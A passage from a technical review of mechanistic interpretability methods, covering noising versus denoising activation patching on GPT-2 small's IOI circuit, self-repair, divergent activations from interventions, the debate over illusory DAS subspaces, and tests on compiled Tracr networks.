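If the interaction were small, noising and denoising would rank components in the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings of the attention heads in GPT-2 small using rank correlation, where 1 means identical order.

| Task | How the counterfactual differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
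| IOI, swapped names | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, ABC prompts | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

A gender-bias task fell in between, at 0.603. On Greater-Than and on IOI with ABC prompts, the two rankings agreed even less in larger models. The correlation was 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than and 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI. A rank correlation counts every head equally, so some of the disagreement may come from heads that hardly matter. But the scores of individual IOI heads show that the rankings also disagree about the most important heads.

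Wang and colleagues sorted those heads by function. Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads signal that a name has occurred before and where it occurred. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the repeated subject) pass this on to the end of the sentence, where it steers the *name mover* heads away from "John". The name movers copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Two *negative name movers* instead lower the score of the name they attend to. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9. The effects are averages over 1,000 pairs of IOI and ABC prompts, and the ranks are out of 144.

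| Head | Function | Denoising effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | −0.443 | 0.378 (10) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

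Putting L9H9's clean output into an ABC run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head does. Removing the same output from a clean run lowers it by only 0.294 (2.575 − 2.281). Both measurements are sound, but the first measures what L9H9 can supply when nothing else provides the answer, while the second measures how much the network loses without it when everything else works. For L9H6, the two effects have opposite signs, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that this name mover harms the task.

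L5H5 has the opposite profile. It marks the repeated name's position, but an ABC prompt normally contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so this can't favour either name and the denoising effect is almost zero. In a clean run, later heads use the signal to pick the right name, and removing it lowers the metric by 1.082.

Each ranking misses a different part of the published circuit, which has 26 heads. Noising ranks all nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only L5H5 that high. Denoising ranks four heads that behave like name movers between 4th and 12th, while noising ranks them between 15th and 128th. The denoising effect also varies widely across prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average.

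### What a closer counterfactual hides

Swapping the two names brings the rankings close to agreement, but noising would then leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second with ABC prompts.

Such a pair can't reveal components that only detect a repetition (see the first section). With ABC prompts, the induction heads' effects consist almost entirely of interaction, so a counterfactual that suppresses the interaction also suppresses the evidence for these heads.

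A closer counterfactual makes an experiment cleaner because it isolates a narrow difference between two inputs. Patching by noising or by denoising then gives nearly the same ranking of attention heads. This agreement doesn't show that the ranking is complete, because both can miss the same heads for the same reason.

### Self-repair and backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, they expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to push the output toward the correct name. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest direct influence *backup name movers*. Their response is an example of *self-repair*, in which later components change their output in a way that offsets an ablation.

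McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected was the cause, is therefore not necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then measured every layer's *direct effect*, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the predicted word.

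In some cases a later attention layer increased its direct effect after the ablation, which McGrath and colleagues named the *Hydra effect*. They also found that some late MLP layers, which normally lower the predicted word's logit, lowered it less after an ablation. Around the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes, and nearly all of that compensation came from the MLPs.

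Self-repair can also occur without a backup component taking over. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the MLP's subtraction disappears too. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) traces part of the IOI repair to a similar process. Negative heads such as L10H7 attend to a word that the network is about to copy and lower that word's logit. When the name movers are ablated, the network predicts the answer less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. The two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair that follows the ablation.

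Backup heads are harder to find, because some have little effect until the primary heads are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a fully dormant backup can give the same result as an irrelevant head on every measurement made of it in the intact network. They instead measure each head's ablation effect with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by the increase. This ranked a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, didn't reveal the backups, so the increase was specific to removing the name movers.

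The data don't support reading every negative interaction as a sign of backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers have about the same noising effect with or without the name movers. The effect of L10H2 rises clearly, from 0.05 to 0.31, although the head's interaction with the network as a whole is small. L11H2 goes from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24).

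### The replacement also changes the repair

The amount of self-repair also varies within a network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured it for single heads on ordinary text by subtracting the change in the head's direct effect from the change in the correct word's logit. If an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. Many late heads showed some repair on average, but the amount varied widely between words and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

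Part of the compensation for a removed head came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the divisor shrinks and the remaining contributions to the logit grow. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in the model Pythia-160M on the words where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 90.66% of those words under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct word's logit even when the head had been helping. Across many layers, normalisation alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide.

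They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They place each replacement on a scale where a dose of 1 is the component's clean activation, −1 is its activation on the counterfactual prompt, and 0 is the midpoint. The contribution of a later component then follows a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

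A component with a negative slope is a *counterweight*. It already opposes the earlier component in the intact network, and its opposition shrinks as the dose falls. A backup that switched on only after a failure would instead give a flat line followed by a jump. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of 81 later components had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two other doses fairly well. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that the method could be applied to fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

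On this account, zero and mean ablation are uncontrolled doses that vary from prompt to prompt, and so does the opposition they trigger. That would explain much of the noise in earlier measurements. However, the line holds only between −1 and 1, and three of the ten IOI heads don't fit it. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, but this doesn't contradict the 30% figure because they used a different task and a measure that cancels changes common to both runs. It still looks doubtful that a single mechanism explains all self-repair, since L11H2 moves like a counterweight, while L10H2 has almost no effect in the intact network and is closer to a dormant backup.

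### Replacing several components

Components also interact when they are replaced together. In GPT-2 small, replacing all 144 heads with their ABC activations lowers the IOI logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 circuit heads lowers it by 4.75. Replacing all the heads has the smaller effect because of how the other 118 behave. Replacing those 118 lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit heads have already been replaced. A faithfulness score measures only the effect with the circuit intact.

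On Greater-Than, ablating the second MLP layer (MLP1, counting from 0) lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating the third (MLP2) lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, well above the sum of 0.891, because each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the test on all six pairs of the first four MLP layers, using counterfactual instead of mean ablation. Each pair's interaction kept its sign, so at least in this case the sign didn't depend on the type of ablation.

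### Compiled programs

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on networks from Tracr, a compiler that turns a human-written program into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in all 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, a public collection. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where replacing the component changed the output.

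The compiler's design explains this. Tracr stores each program variable in separate directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if one operation combines the replaced variable with another that also differs between the two inputs, for example by comparing two counts. Trained networks don't separate their variables so neatly. A method that ranks components correctly in most compiled programs has therefore not been tested on the kind of interaction that makes L9H9's two scores differ.

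### Should researchers remove the interaction?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against trying to remove interactions from the measurement. Controlling for every interaction exactly would mean testing combinations of components, and the number of combinations grows too quickly for large models. Denoising removes a component's interaction with its bypass, but it also loses the induction heads. They recommend instead reporting the interaction as a finding, as epidemiologists do. In one study of a stomach infection, drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older ones, so a single figure for alcohol's effect would not have described both groups.

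In the IOI circuit, the interaction reflects how a component's effect depends on the rest of the network. It is strongly negative for the name movers, whose contribution the rest of the network can largely replace, and positive for the induction heads, which help only when later heads can use their signal. Measuring it takes only one extra run per component and one counterfactual run that all components share.

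An interaction score is harder to interpret in a network that nobody has studied yet. The negative name movers have a positive interaction too, although they harm performance on the task, so the sign alone doesn't identify a head's function. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret their scores because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what each group of heads does, partly by ablating whole groups at once. They also caution that the IOI circuit divides unusually cleanly into groups with separate functions. Where functions overlap, one score may combine several relationships, and only further ablations could separate them.

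## Replacement activations the network would never produce

The interaction effect exists only when some input produces the replacement activation, and for many replacements no input does. A network's *natural distribution* consists of the activations it produces on ordinary inputs without intervention. An intervention *diverges* when it creates an activation outside that distribution, and its measured effect may then come from a state the network never enters by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found divergence in all three intervention methods it measured. It argues that whether divergence matters depends on how the later layers respond and on what the researcher is claiming.

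### How natural activations combine into unnatural ones

Averaging is the simplest route. If a component's activations lie on a circle, their average is the centre, which no input produces.

Mixing activations from different inputs can also produce values the network never would. Many experiments do this by replacing only part of an activation, such as a few neurons. Suppose two neurons' values fill a disc of radius r. Relative to the disc's centre, one input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). A patch that takes the first value from the first input and the second value from the second input produces (r, r), which is √2 × r from the centre, about 41% farther than the disc's edge.

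Grant and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that patching neurons between natural activations always gives another natural activation. Then any combination of values that the neurons take separately must also be natural, because we can build it by starting from a natural activation with the right first value and patching in each remaining value from a natural activation that has it. If the set of natural activations is convex, it must therefore be a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes. For any other convex shape, the theorem guarantees that some pairs of activations give a divergent mixture, but not that most pairs do.

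Replacing a whole component avoids mixing inside it, but the residual stream then adds the component's new output to activations that bypassed it and come from a different input. Replacing the entire stream at one token position still leaves the other positions unchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give an example from Pythia-410m, using pairs of movie reviews with opposite sentiment. Copying the stream at just the adjective and the verb shifted the output about 120% as far as replacing the whole review did, beyond the output for either review. Copying every position at one layer, between reviews of equal length, exactly reproduces the run on the review being copied from.

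### Learning which part to replace

Researchers often suspect that a network stores a variable along a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses the effects of patching to learn that direction, or a subspace of several directions. The researcher first writes a simple algorithm that the network might implement and chooses one of the algorithm's variables. For IOI, this could be whether the repeated name comes first or second. Training then repeats four steps.

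1. Run the network on a clean and a counterfactual input, and express both activations in a new set of coordinates.
2. Take the coordinates assigned to the variable from the counterfactual activation and all the others from the clean one.
3. Convert the mixture back to the original coordinates and let the clean run continue from it.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer when only that variable changes, and adjust the coordinates by gradient descent to bring the two closer.

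The network's weights stay fixed. *Boundless DAS*, a variant, also learns how many coordinates the variable needs. With a single direction v of length 1, clean activation h and counterfactual activation h′, the patched activation is

h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

The usual score is *interchange accuracy*, the share of test pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer.

DAS always inserts a mixture of the activations from two inputs, and it searches for the mixture that best produces the desired output. Its standard training objective does not favour natural mixtures over unnatural ones.

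### Measured divergence

Grant and colleagues measured divergence in three kinds of intervention. The first is meant to turn one condition into another by adding the difference between their average activations. They applied it in every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 100 contexts and four token positions. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as weighted sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They used 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model. The third is Boundless DAS, which they tested on 1,000 patched activations in a 7-billion-parameter language model.

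They compared natural and patched activations by *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. As a baseline, they measured the distance between two sets of natural activations. All three methods produced distances above this baseline, including for interventions that reliably changed the behaviour as intended.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) found the same for sparse autoencoders using a different measure, the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between reconstructions and real activations was 1.99, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the corresponding distances were 6.91 and 2.60.

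Neither measure shows that an experiment reached a wrong conclusion, and Grant and colleagues stress this about their own measure. Both distances include differences along directions that have no effect on the later layers, so a large distance can have no consequences. A small distance can still matter if the intervention moves an activation across a threshold.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

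Grant and colleagues call divergence *harmless* if it doesn't affect the later computation. Suppose the next step multiplies an activation h by a matrix W. If W maps a vector n to zero, then W(h + n) = Wh, so adding n to h doesn't change the result. The vectors that W maps to zero form its *null space*. More generally, a shift n is harmless for a later computation f on a set of activations if f(h + n) = f(h) for every h in the set. For example, if the later layers' output depends only on whether a value is positive or negative, replacing 3 with 1 has no effect, even if 1 never occurs alongside the other values in that activation.

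Whether a shift in activations is harmless depends on what the researcher is claiming. A shift that doesn't change the final output may still change an intermediate layer, and would then mislead a researcher studying that layer.

Divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs, and so undermines a claim about how the network normally works. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network of three units that output zero unless their input is positive. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of their outputs is above zero. Each class has two possible activations. To turn class-B activations into class A, the intervention adds the difference between the class averages to them.

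| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, plus difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, plus difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intervention changes both B cases to class A. In the first, it works entirely through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. A researcher who looked only at the output would count this as a success.

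Grant and colleagues report that the effect disappears when they move the patched activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations, and they conclude that divergence caused it. The last row of the table, which follows from their weights, weakens that argument. That point is the average of the two A activations, and the network doesn't assign the average to class A either. The correction also removes the effect in the second B case, where the intervention used an ordinary pathway. Unit 3's activity is better evidence of a hidden pathway than the effect's disappearance after the correction.

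A hidden pathway can also change behaviour only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. After the patch in the first B case, the network chooses C once the signal exceeds 0.75, whereas with natural activations the signal would have to exceed 1.25. A test that used only signals below 0.75 would therefore miss the change. They call this a *dormant behavioural change* and note that ruling it out would require testing every context.

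*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, applies the distinction automatically. It fits a normal distribution to each component's natural activations and flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the variance and correlation of the coordinates, is above 2. It labels a flagged activation pernicious if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the outputs, and harmless otherwise.

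Both thresholds are questionable. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. In a normal distribution with that many dimensions, a typical point is about 28 from the mean, so a cutoff of 2 would flag nearly every natural activation unless the software rescales the distance. Effect size is also a poor guide to mechanism. A slightly unusual activation can have a large effect through an ordinary pathway, and a dormant change may have no effect in the contexts tested.

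### The counterfactual latent loss

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence while DAS learns its subspace. If a patch should produce a state where one variable equals u and another equals w, they collect natural activations from inputs with exactly those values and average them. The average, h_CL, is the *counterfactual latent* vector. They then penalise the patched activation for differing from it:

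CL loss = ½ ‖h_patched − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h_patched, h_CL)

The first term penalises distance and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training minimises the ordinary DAS loss plus this loss times an adjustable weight.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, small weights reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange accuracy. Grant and colleagues also tested a version of the loss that replaces the DAS loss and applies only to the subspaces assigned to the variables. They used synthetic activations with ten classes arranged on a two-by-five grid, plus 16 dimensions of noise. Along the two meaningful dimensions, the distance was 0.032 with the DAS loss and 0.007 with the new one. Accuracy was above 99% with both.

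The new loss also gave higher accuracy when Grant and colleagues learned a subspace on one group of classes and tested it on an unfamiliar group with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, the distance in training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the unfamiliar group. Those runs used three objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of the relationship.

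The loss makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. It penalises harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and the transfer results come only from small synthetic networks. The loss also needs natural inputs with the right combination of values. Such inputs were so rare in the language-model dataset that Grant and colleagues had to generate new text, and a combination that never occurs has no target. The target is also an average, and in their example the average of two class-A activations isn't recognised as class A.

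### A direction that works for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how subspace patching can activate a hidden pathway even when the direction seems to encode the right variable. The paper studies the hidden layer of an MLP block. In GPT-2 small, this layer has 3,072 values, which a matrix W turns into the 768 values that the block adds to the residual stream. The null space of W therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions.

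The construction needs two perpendicular directions of length 1.

- The *disconnected* direction d differs between the two inputs, but Wd = 0, so it can't affect the output.
- The *dormant* direction s could change the output, but has the same value on both inputs, so s · h′ = s · h.

Neither does anything when patched alone. A patch along d changes a value that W discards, and a patch along s replaces a value with an identical one. Now patch along their normalised sum, v = (d + s)/√2. The s terms cancel in the difference between the inputs:

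v · h′ − v · h = (d · h′ − d · h)/√2

Substituting this into the patching formula gives

h_patched = h + ½ (d · h′ − d · h)(d + s)

and multiplying by W removes d:

W h_patched = W h + ½ (d · h′ − d · h) W s

The difference between the two inputs' activations along d determines how far the patch moves the activation along s. The block's output therefore changes along a direction that neither input would have activated.

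Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. When x = 1, patching from x′ = 5 along the sum of the first two directions changes the hidden layer from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. Patching the third value alone also gives 5, so you can't tell from the outputs which direction the network normally uses.

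To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a learned direction that lies in the null space of W and patch along the rest. If the direction works for the right reason, most of the effect should remain.

### Cases in language models

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction that encodes which name comes first in an IOI sentence. They searched the layer-8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream just after it. The first four rows of the table give the average fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the aim of the patch.

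| Patch | MLP hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Null-space part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| *Interchange accuracy of the learned direction* | 4.2% | 74.8% |

In the MLP, the learned direction has a large effect, although replacing the entire hidden layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. Most of the effect disappears when the direction's null-space part is removed. The residual-stream direction passes a similar test. No part of the stream is disconnected from every later head, so Makelov and colleagues instead used the part that does not affect where the three name movers attend.

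They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. That direction's effect can't depend on anything the MLP learned in training.

Their second case was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) fitted a separate direction to each of 40 pairs of facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The directions often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the directions' null-space part, and patching the entire MLP layer did almost nothing. They show that such a patch corresponds to a small permanent edit to the MLP's weights. This may explain why other researchers could rewrite facts by editing layers that don't seem to store them.

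Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. Suppose an early component sends a signal to a later one through the residual stream. Every MLP between them receives the signal, so its wide hidden layer will usually vary with the signal, partly in the null space of W. The hidden layer will also contain some direction that W converts into the signal. Both conditions hold even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

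### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that these directions are common in MLPs but reject the word "illusion". They regard the existence of these directions as a fact about the geometry of distributed representations. Natural activations vary in many directions, and some of that variation can lie in the null space of the next matrix.

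Wu and colleagues first object that the detection test rejects good directions. In the copying network, the third hidden value obviously carries the signal. Removing the null-space part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the original effect. They add that rescaling the vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, would make the direction look even worse. But the rescaled patch gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the direction passes.

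However, the illusory direction also passes after rescaling. The network has one output, so only one direction lies outside the null space, and both remainders point along it. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test works. Real MLPs have hundreds of outputs, and the test clearly separated the two IOI directions.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. An interchange accuracy of 4.2% means the MLP direction almost never changed the answer, and they would treat that as a failure to find anything. Their replication gave about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, so the two groups agree on the measurements. They also object to fitting a direction to a single pair of facts, which risks overfitting and tests only the trivial algorithm "return the other prompt's answer".

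Makelov and colleagues had argued that low accuracy doesn't make the effect negligible, because several components usually contribute to the same answer, and three that each removed half the logit difference would together reverse it. They had also tested the IOI direction on sentences with new names and templates. But the conference version of their paper, whose authors include Atticus Geiger, also an author of the reply, adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

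The two sides also disagree about what counts as the true mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that the copying network's hidden layer can be rotated so that the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and that the layer-8 MLP might contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects normally cancel. They think the second possibility is unlikely, because strong signals should rarely cancel exactly and because a random MLP contains such directions too.

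An evaluation that requires high accuracy on held-out examples doesn't rule out the problem, although Wu and colleagues are right that neither case would pass one. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on one set of pairs, tested it on another, and compared its effect with that of copying the whole activation. On a sentiment task in six small models, copying along a single direction in the last state before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of copying the whole state.

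They explain the excess with an approximation. Let Δ be the change in the activation between the inputs, and w the direction in which the output score rises fastest. For small changes,

effect of patching along v ≈ (w · v)(v · Δ)

and the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole, w · Δ. One direction can exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), the whole has no effect. The direction halfway between them has an effect of ½, and the perpendicular one has an effect of −½. This is Makelov and colleagues' construction, with Δ as the disconnected direction and w as the dormant one.

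DAS normally rewards a larger effect, so it tends to choose such in-between directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input rather than exceed it, and most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. The same comparison qualifies Makelov and colleagues' success case. Their residual-stream direction had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream, so some of the measured effect of a mostly faithful direction can come from how DAS selected it.

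Wu and colleagues call these directions "discoveries about distributed representations", which is reasonable if the question is how the network could respond. But the MLP direction is misleading as evidence of how the network processes ordinary inputs. The next section describes a benchmark that deliberately plants such pathways to test for this problem.

### Returning to natural activations

Choosing subspaces that vary independently can make unnatural mixtures less likely when values from different inputs are combined. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into subspaces with low mutual information, meaning that the value in one reveals little about the others. The disconnected and dormant mixture should fail this criterion, since the direction and its complement depend strongly on each other.

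Another approach corrects the activation after the intervention. Luo and colleagues trained a *diffusion model*, the kind of model that generates images by removing noise, on a billion residual-stream activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. In training, they mix a real activation z with random noise ε,

z_t = (1 − t) z + t ε

and the diffusion model learns which way to move z_t to recover z. To correct an edited activation, they mix it equally with noise (t = 0.5) and then remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides unnatural details, and the model fills them in with values typical of real activations.

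For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, activations that the largest diffusion model generated from pure noise had a Fréchet distance of 0.53 from real ones, compared with 1.99 for sparse-autoencoder reconstructions. In the larger Llama, replacing activations with versions that had been noised and then denoised raised the language model's loss by 0.051, while replacing them with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions raised it by 0.198.

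Luo and colleagues used the correction for *steering*, in which a researcher adds a direction to the activations to push the text towards a topic or trait. Strong steering often makes text repetitive or incoherent. With the correction, the text was more fluent at the same steering strength. They didn't test it on ablation or patching, where the aim is to measure an effect accurately rather than to produce fluent text.

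The method would need changes for that purpose. The diffusion model treats each token position separately, so it can detect an activation that would be unnatural in any context, but not one that is unnatural only in its current context. Adding noise also discards information, and the corrected activation may differ from the original in ways the researcher did not intend.

The correction may also undo the intervention by restoring the original value, just as the conditional rule for Shapley values would inside a network. This problem limits any method that makes replacements more natural. The researcher still has to decide which features of the original activation the correction is allowed to restore.

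## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

The dispute over Makelov and colleagues' directions is hard to settle because nobody knows independently what the layer-8 MLP in GPT-2 small does. The same difficulty arises whenever two replacements give conflicting results for a component. One result may be wrong, or both may be correct answers to different questions, and only someone who already knows the mechanism can tell which.

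Researchers can't be sure that a circuit they found by hand is the network's actual mechanism. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) replaced the output of each component of GPT-2 small, one at a time, with its output on another IOI input. Some components outside the published circuit had larger effects than some inside it. The circuit may be incomplete, or the replacement may have exaggerated some effects, but this can't be checked because GPT-2 small's actual mechanism is unknown.

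Researchers have built networks whose mechanisms they know at least in part. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights, so researchers know what every component does. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) takes an ordinary trained model and adds a pathway that researchers can switch off. They know exactly which results depend on that pathway, but not how the rest of the model works.

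### Compiling a program into a transformer

Tracr starts from a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation that changes each value in a sequence separately becomes an MLP block, and an operation that gathers values from other positions becomes an attention head. Tracr then assigns the operations to layers and writes out the weights without any training.

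The X-Proportion program takes two steps to output, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5.

1. Mark each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise. This gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.
2. At each position, average the marks at that position and all earlier ones.

The compiled transformer has two layers with one head each. The MLP in the first layer computes the marks, and the head in the second layer averages them. The other two blocks do nothing.

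Compiled networks are much simpler than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and most of the networks have no interaction effects, because each variable has its own directions in the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on a compiled network as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

### One program, two correct circuits

Even for X-Proportion, the program alone doesn't determine the circuit, which Miller and colleagues describe by the edges between components. The marks travel from the MLP to the head and then to the output. Another edge runs directly from the input to the head, and whether it counts as part of the circuit depends on which of the two kinds of ablation is used.

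At position p, this edge carries the sum of two parts, one for the token and one for the position:

edge value = token(p) + position(p)

The head ignores the token part and uses the position part to work out which tokens come earlier. At any given position, the position part is the same for every input.

| Replacement | Token part | Position part | Is the edge in the circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample ablation | Comes from another input | Unchanged | No |
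| Zero ablation | Removed | Removed | Yes |

Resample ablation changes only the part that the head ignores, so the output stays the same. Zero ablation also removes the positions, which the head needs. Mean ablation would preserve the positions if it used a separate mean for each position, but not if it used one mean pooled over all positions. If the reference inputs had scrambled positional signals, resample ablation would insert the wrong positions, and the edge would again count as part of the circuit.

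Neither circuit is wrong, because the program needs the positions but no difference between inputs depends on them. Miller and colleagues conclude that the researcher must decide whether computing the positions is part of the task.

This explains an apparent failure of automatic circuit discovery. An earlier evaluation tested three algorithms on X-Proportion and on Reverse, a compiled program that reverses a list, and they did not fully recover either circuit.

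- *ACDC* starts at the output and works backwards. It ablates each edge in turn and discards it if the output hardly changes.
- *Subnetwork probing* uses gradient descent to learn which parts it can ablate while keeping the output close to the original.
- *Head importance scoring* uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each part, then ranks the parts.

All three used resample ablation or an approximation to it, but the evaluation graded them on the edges that are necessary under zero ablation. Under resample ablation, the positional edge in X-Proportion has an effect of exactly zero, just like an edge that does nothing, so no algorithm could have identified it from those measurements. Resampling also can't detect an edge in Reverse that carries only positions, because the first item in a list of five always moves to fifth place.

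Miller and colleagues compared the algorithms' output with both versions of the correct circuit. The algorithms again fell short when graded against the zero-ablation version, but all three recovered both programs' circuits perfectly when graded against the resample-ablation version. Miller and colleagues had also changed two of the algorithms to score edges instead of whole components, which the earlier evaluation had not done. That change can't explain the difference between the two results, because both comparisons used the same modified algorithms.

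The reverse pairing also works. *Edge pruning*, a method that learns by gradient descent which edges to keep, normally replaces the activations along the other edges with those from a corrupted input. For the compiled programs, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) used zero ablation instead and perfectly recovered both zero-ablation circuits. The search and the answer key therefore need to use the same ablation, but it can be either one. Two programs with a handful of edges are a small test, but the argument about the positional edge doesn't depend on the size of the network.

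Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to IOI. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name comes next, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that decision as given. *MIB* makes a similar point about counterfactual inputs. Replacing a name with a random one narrows the task from producing the correct name to choosing it over the random one. A low score against a published circuit may therefore mean only that the two studies used different ablations.

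### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with known circuits but more realistic weights, so they trained transformers to implement a given program. They combined ordinary training on the correct outputs with two kinds of replacement.

1. Replace a variable in the program, and the corresponding component in the network, with its value on another input. Penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.
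2. Replace a component that should not be in the circuit with its value on another input. Penalise the network if its output changes.

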